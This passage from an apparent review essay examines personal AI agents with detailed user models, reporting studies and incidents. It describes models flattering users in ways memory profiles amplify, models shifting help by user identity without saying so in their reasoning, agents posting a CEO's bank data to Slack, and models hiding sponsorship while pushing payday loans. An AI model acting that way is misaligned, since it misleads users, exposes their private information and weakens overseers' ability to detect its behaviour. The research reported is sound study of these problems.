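The lottery agents' 74% and the best interview twins' 73% would be high enough for the invitation, if they carried over to it, but not for either of the last two decisions. The class's 62% would be too low even for the invitation. But p is the agent's chance of being right about this particular choice, and an average can hide large differences between choices. The lottery agent that learned from past choices was right 99% of the time on easy pairs, where one option was usually plainly better, and 69% on hard ones. An agent that could tell easy choices from hard ones would act on the easy ones and ask the user about the hard ones. But the easy choices are mostly those where people agree, so they require the least knowledge of the user.

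Better models may not be accurate enough for the highest-stakes decisions. If people repeat their answers to yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and the changes are random, even a perfect predictor can be right at most 89% of the time. People are probably more consistent about expensive flights than about survey questions. When they aren't, the agent has to ask, because the user has no settled answer to predict.

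A surrogate at a hospital bedside usually can't ask the patient, so a prediction that is right 68% of the time may be the best anyone can do. A personal agent can nearly always ask its user, so on serious decisions its predictions have to be better than asking her, not just more accurate than her relatives' predictions.

Being able to undo mistakes lowers G only to the extent that the user notices them. If she caught one wrong booking in ten in time to cancel it for free, G for the flight would fall from 700 to about 630, and the agent would still need to be right 98.9% of the time.

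## What a detailed user model does to the agent's conduct and to privacy

An agent that knows its user well can act for her more often without asking. The same knowledge may lead it to agree with her when she is wrong, or to tell a colleague something she meant only for her doctor. The fix for each problem depends on its source, because deleting the agent's notes about her won't solve a problem that its access to her email would cause anyway.

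### Agreeing with the user

Suppose the user turns her brother down again and then asks her agent whether she was wrong. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how models answer questions like this. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, and collected about 90 queries from each. Five models then gave advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

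Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
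| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, the profile increased sycophancy much more than the conversations it came from did. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic even after conversations that had nothing to do with the student. GPT-5.1 did not become noticeably more sycophantic when it was given a profile.

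In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a user profile separately from that of other kinds of context. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with something it should challenge, each suited to a particular invented person. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised wrongful agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was about as large for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

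A profile of somebody else made little difference. This is awkward for supporters of explicit models, because it means that an accurate profile causes more flattery than an inaccurate one. Jain and colleagues found something similar with politics, where explanations moved towards a student's views only if the model had inferred those views correctly. A user who carefully corrects her agent's notes may therefore also make it more inclined to agree with her. (A profile with one wrong line is still mostly hers, though, and neither experiment tested that.)

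An agent without a readable profile would probably still have this problem if it could read the user's old messages. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions after the user had mentioned something misleading in an earlier conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer the remark suggested 19% of the time with no memory, 33% with the full past dialogue, and between 32% and 43% with seven memory systems. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 27%, 45%, and between 44% and 65%. The raw transcript alone caused much of the increase, and some memory systems added to it.

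An agent that sees only the current request avoids this source of flattery, but Jain and colleagues' first column shows how much flattery remains. Some of it may come from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness, and its rate of wrongful agreement was about 3 points higher than when the judges rewarded the opposite qualities. Another language model had written the scoring guide for "social harmony", which favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

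### Using less of what the agent knows

The obvious reply is to let the agent remember a great deal but use only what the task needs. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on this. The median model failed 97% of the flattery tests, but that isn't an everyday rate. The researchers had searched for cases that provoke failure, and a model failed a case if any one of three attempts went wrong. Their comparison of ways to limit memory is more useful:

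| Memories the model receives | Lets an irrelevant memory affect the answer | Flatters the user | Fails to use a memory it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only those very similar to the request | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those another language model selects | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict filter works mainly by leaving the model with almost no information about the user. Instructions to be careful have the same fault to a lesser degree. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, it handled conflicts between memory and evidence better in some set-ups, but its personalised answers scored 13 to 21 points lower. Asking it "Are you sure?" made its results worse overall.

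More specific instructions worked better. Pulipaka and colleagues got the best balance from a prompt that told models to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. They also found only a weak relationship between how well a model used helpful memories and how often it flattered the user. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests developers could reduce flattery without giving up personalisation.

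Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for correction. This would work for a question about history, but less well for the question about her brother, because the profile also holds the best grounds for disagreeing with her, such as her wish to see more of her family. The agent needs that information and has to be willing to use it to disagree with her.

### Treating some users differently

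Agents often receive information that identifies their users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes the user's account email address in the model's input, and OpenClaw prompts users for their name during set-up. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied the effects of this information in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026). They gave Claude 280 user identities: 70 prominent people in AI, 70 invented names paired with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 ordinary members of the public.

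Two of the four tasks measured self-prediction. In one, Claude chose between two actions in a dilemma and said how confident it was that it would act that way. In the other, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question. Its stated confidence was lower with prominent AI figures than with ordinary people, by 1.4 points in the first task and 1.5 points in the second. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points. These results show that Claude makes less confident predictions about itself with these people, but they don't show that it would act differently in a dilemma.

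The other two tasks measured what Claude did. It graded other answers slightly more harshly for the prominent AI figures, by 0.11 points out of 10. On requests that might be harmful, it refused these figures about as often as anyone else, but the help it gave varied a good deal from person to person. Askell received substantive help 8 percentage points more often than average, and the linguist Emily Bender 13 percentage points less often.

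People can't easily tell from a model's reasoning whether the user's identity has changed its behaviour. Claude's reasoning, which the researchers could see only in summary, mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials. In a 24-model comparison that focused on Askell, the older GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, though some still changed their behaviour.

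Most users of personal agents aren't famous, so a model won't recognise their names. But the invented people with AI employers also produced shifts in the same direction, though smaller ones, so a person's employer alone may have some effect. A company that tests an agent with made-up names and firms may therefore not see how it treats real ones.

This problem doesn't depend on a detailed profile. An email address alone produced the same general pattern, and a personal agent can hardly read its user's mail without seeing her address. Software could replace her name with a neutral label when her identity is irrelevant, such as when the agent compares two insurance policies. That might help, but nobody has shown that it would, and models can identify some authors from their writing style. A personal agent is also supposed to treat its user as a particular person, so equal treatment is harder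 to define for it than for a chatbot, and the worry is about differences that she can't see and wouldn't want.

### Information in the wrong setting

In October 2026, several outlets reported that an agent had posted chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that this happened after agents had shared one cloud computer. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (InternetUA, 2026) instead attributes it to a mix-up over chat names. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mac was mortified.

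The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains what went wrong. It holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, so whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it and on what terms. Sharing Mac's bank balance was fine in a conversation with his own agent and would have been fine in a message to his accountant. Sharing it in the company chat broke the norms under which the agent had received it.

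Neither explanation of the incident involves a model of Mac's goals. Any agent that can read a bank account and post to Slack can make this mistake, even if it has no notes about its user. The same is true of a case in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026), where a man said that Meta's Muse had given his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace and sent them to his home. A list of permissions would help only if it covered information and recipients as well as actions, because permission to post to Slack doesn't specify what the agent may post there.

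*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models respect contextual integrity. The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 facts about each one's health, money, relationships and other matters, and gave each person about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. For every task, GPT-5 labelled which facts the recipient needed and which would be inappropriate to share, answering as people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The models being tested then received all the facts about a person and wrote the message for each task.

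| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they didn't belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column counts a fact as leaked if it slipped out in any of five attempts at any task, so it measures the worst case. That is harsh but reasonable, because a person can't take a secret back. It also means that leaks build up with use. If each message has a chance p of revealing a certain fact, the chance that at least one of n messages reveals it is

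1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message independently has a 1% chance of leaking information, the chance of at least one leak in 40 messages is 33%. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40.

Models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14% of those it didn't need. Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't solve this, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

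Training may work better than instructions. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of the facts over 48 of these tasks before special training and under 5% afterwards. A low figure is only useful if the messages still contain what the recipient needs, because a model can avoid leaks by revealing nothing. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning, even on harmless material, can make a model worse at judging what information belongs in which setting. Anyone who trains a digital twin would need to retest its discretion afterwards.

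Another approach is to divide the profile by setting, so that an agent writing to a landlord never sees the health section. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) studies whether reorganising the same memories reduces unintended use. The paper also points out that some entries depend on others for their meaning. One test profile includes the entry "She began weekly therapy sessions", and only earlier entries make clear that "she" is the user's girlfriend. If software files these entries separately, the agent may not be able to tell whose therapy it is.

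### What a message gives away without saying it

An agent can also reveal something about its user without stating it. *BenchPreS* looks at how models use stored preferences, such as writing style, in messages to other people. It found that models that follow a user's preferences more closely also apply them more often where they don't belong. For example, a user who likes jokes in her chats may not want one in a letter to the tax office.

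A private fact can shape a message that never mentions it. *InferPriv* (2026) asks whether recipients could infer sensitive facts from the cues an agent leaves in everyday messages. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) asks whether an observer could tell from a model's output that a particular memory had been present. It argues that if an irrelevant memory detectably affects a routine message, the memory has already leaked outside its proper context, even if nobody can work out what it contained.

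Any useful assistant inevitably reveals some information about its user. Suppose the user has a medical appointment every Tuesday evening, so her agent always offers her brother a different day. The offers carry some information about the appointment, and he may notice the pattern. An agent that stored nothing and asked her each time would produce the same pattern, because she would give the same answers. But an agent can leave out details he doesn't need, for example by saying "Tuesdays don't work", which reveals much less than "Tuesdays don't work because of the clinic".

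Most of the disclosure problem therefore comes from access to facts, whether or not the agent builds a profile from them. A mailbox contains most of what a profile would, including other people's secrets. A profile adds conclusions that nobody wrote down, such as a suspected illness, and makes them available for every task. An agent that receives only the facts it needs for the current task has less to leak, though somebody still has to choose those facts.

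### Who the model works for

An agent that never discloses what it knows about its user could still use that knowledge against her. Talebirad and colleagues imagine a system that notices a student drifting away from her goals over several weeks. A system working for the student can point this out to her, while one working for a platform can use the drift to target advertising and make her more dependent on the service. Similarly, an entry recording that a woman feels guilty about her brother could help her agent suggest Sunday lunch with him, or help a shop choose which evening to offer her an expensive present to send him instead.

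Cheong and colleagues describe how such steering might look in practice. In the sponsored-products test they cite, the models also concealed from users that products were sponsored, and promoted payday loans when given hidden instructions to do so. They left things out and framed the choices to suit the sponsor, which didn't require outright lies and is hard for a user to notice.

Keeping the profile on the user's own computer gives only limited protection if the language model runs on a company's servers, because the agent has to send the relevant parts of the profile there with each request. Talebirad and colleagues therefore favour running the model locally too, and note that small models are becoming more capable. On Ancell's account of the Slack incident, separate computers might have kept Mac's balances out of the company chat. Where the profile is stored does not affect whether the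 model flatters the user, because the model receives the same text either way.

Inspecting the model lets a user correct false entries, but it doesn't show her what a company does with the true ones. The experiments on flattery suggest that true entries also cause problems. Users may not inspect the model often, just as few Habermolt users revised the opinions their agents had written.

There is better evidence that removing information changes behaviour. When Pulipaka and colleagues switched memories off, flattery fell substantially, and when they swapped memories between test cases, irrelevant use of memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of its earlier rate. But these experiments removed the information completely. Deleting an entry may leave the old conversations in place, and Xiang and colleagues' results suggest that those conversations can cause much of the same flattery.

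Leaving out a readable profile makes the user no safer from the company that runs the agent. The company may still hold the logs and could infer the same things from them, while the user has no profile to check. Keeping nothing after each task would give the company less to exploit, but the user would have to explain herself again every time.

Loyalty duties address control more directly. In 2015 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a financial adviser. Lawmakers discussed such ideas, but Cheong and colleagues report that the debate stayed mostly academic, partly because a platform serves many users whose interests conflict. The idea fits a personal agent better because it acts for one person. Agency law already forbids human agents from using a client's information for their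 own purposes or taking secret commissions. Enforcement is difficult because a user can't complain about a cheaper flight that her agent never showed her.

Users may be able to protect themselves from some of this steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the effect in every one. A user could put such a prompt in her agent's standing instructions to cover purchases it makes while she is asleep. But she would have to know she needed it, and the paper does not present teaching users to protect themselves as an answer to harmful sponsored products.
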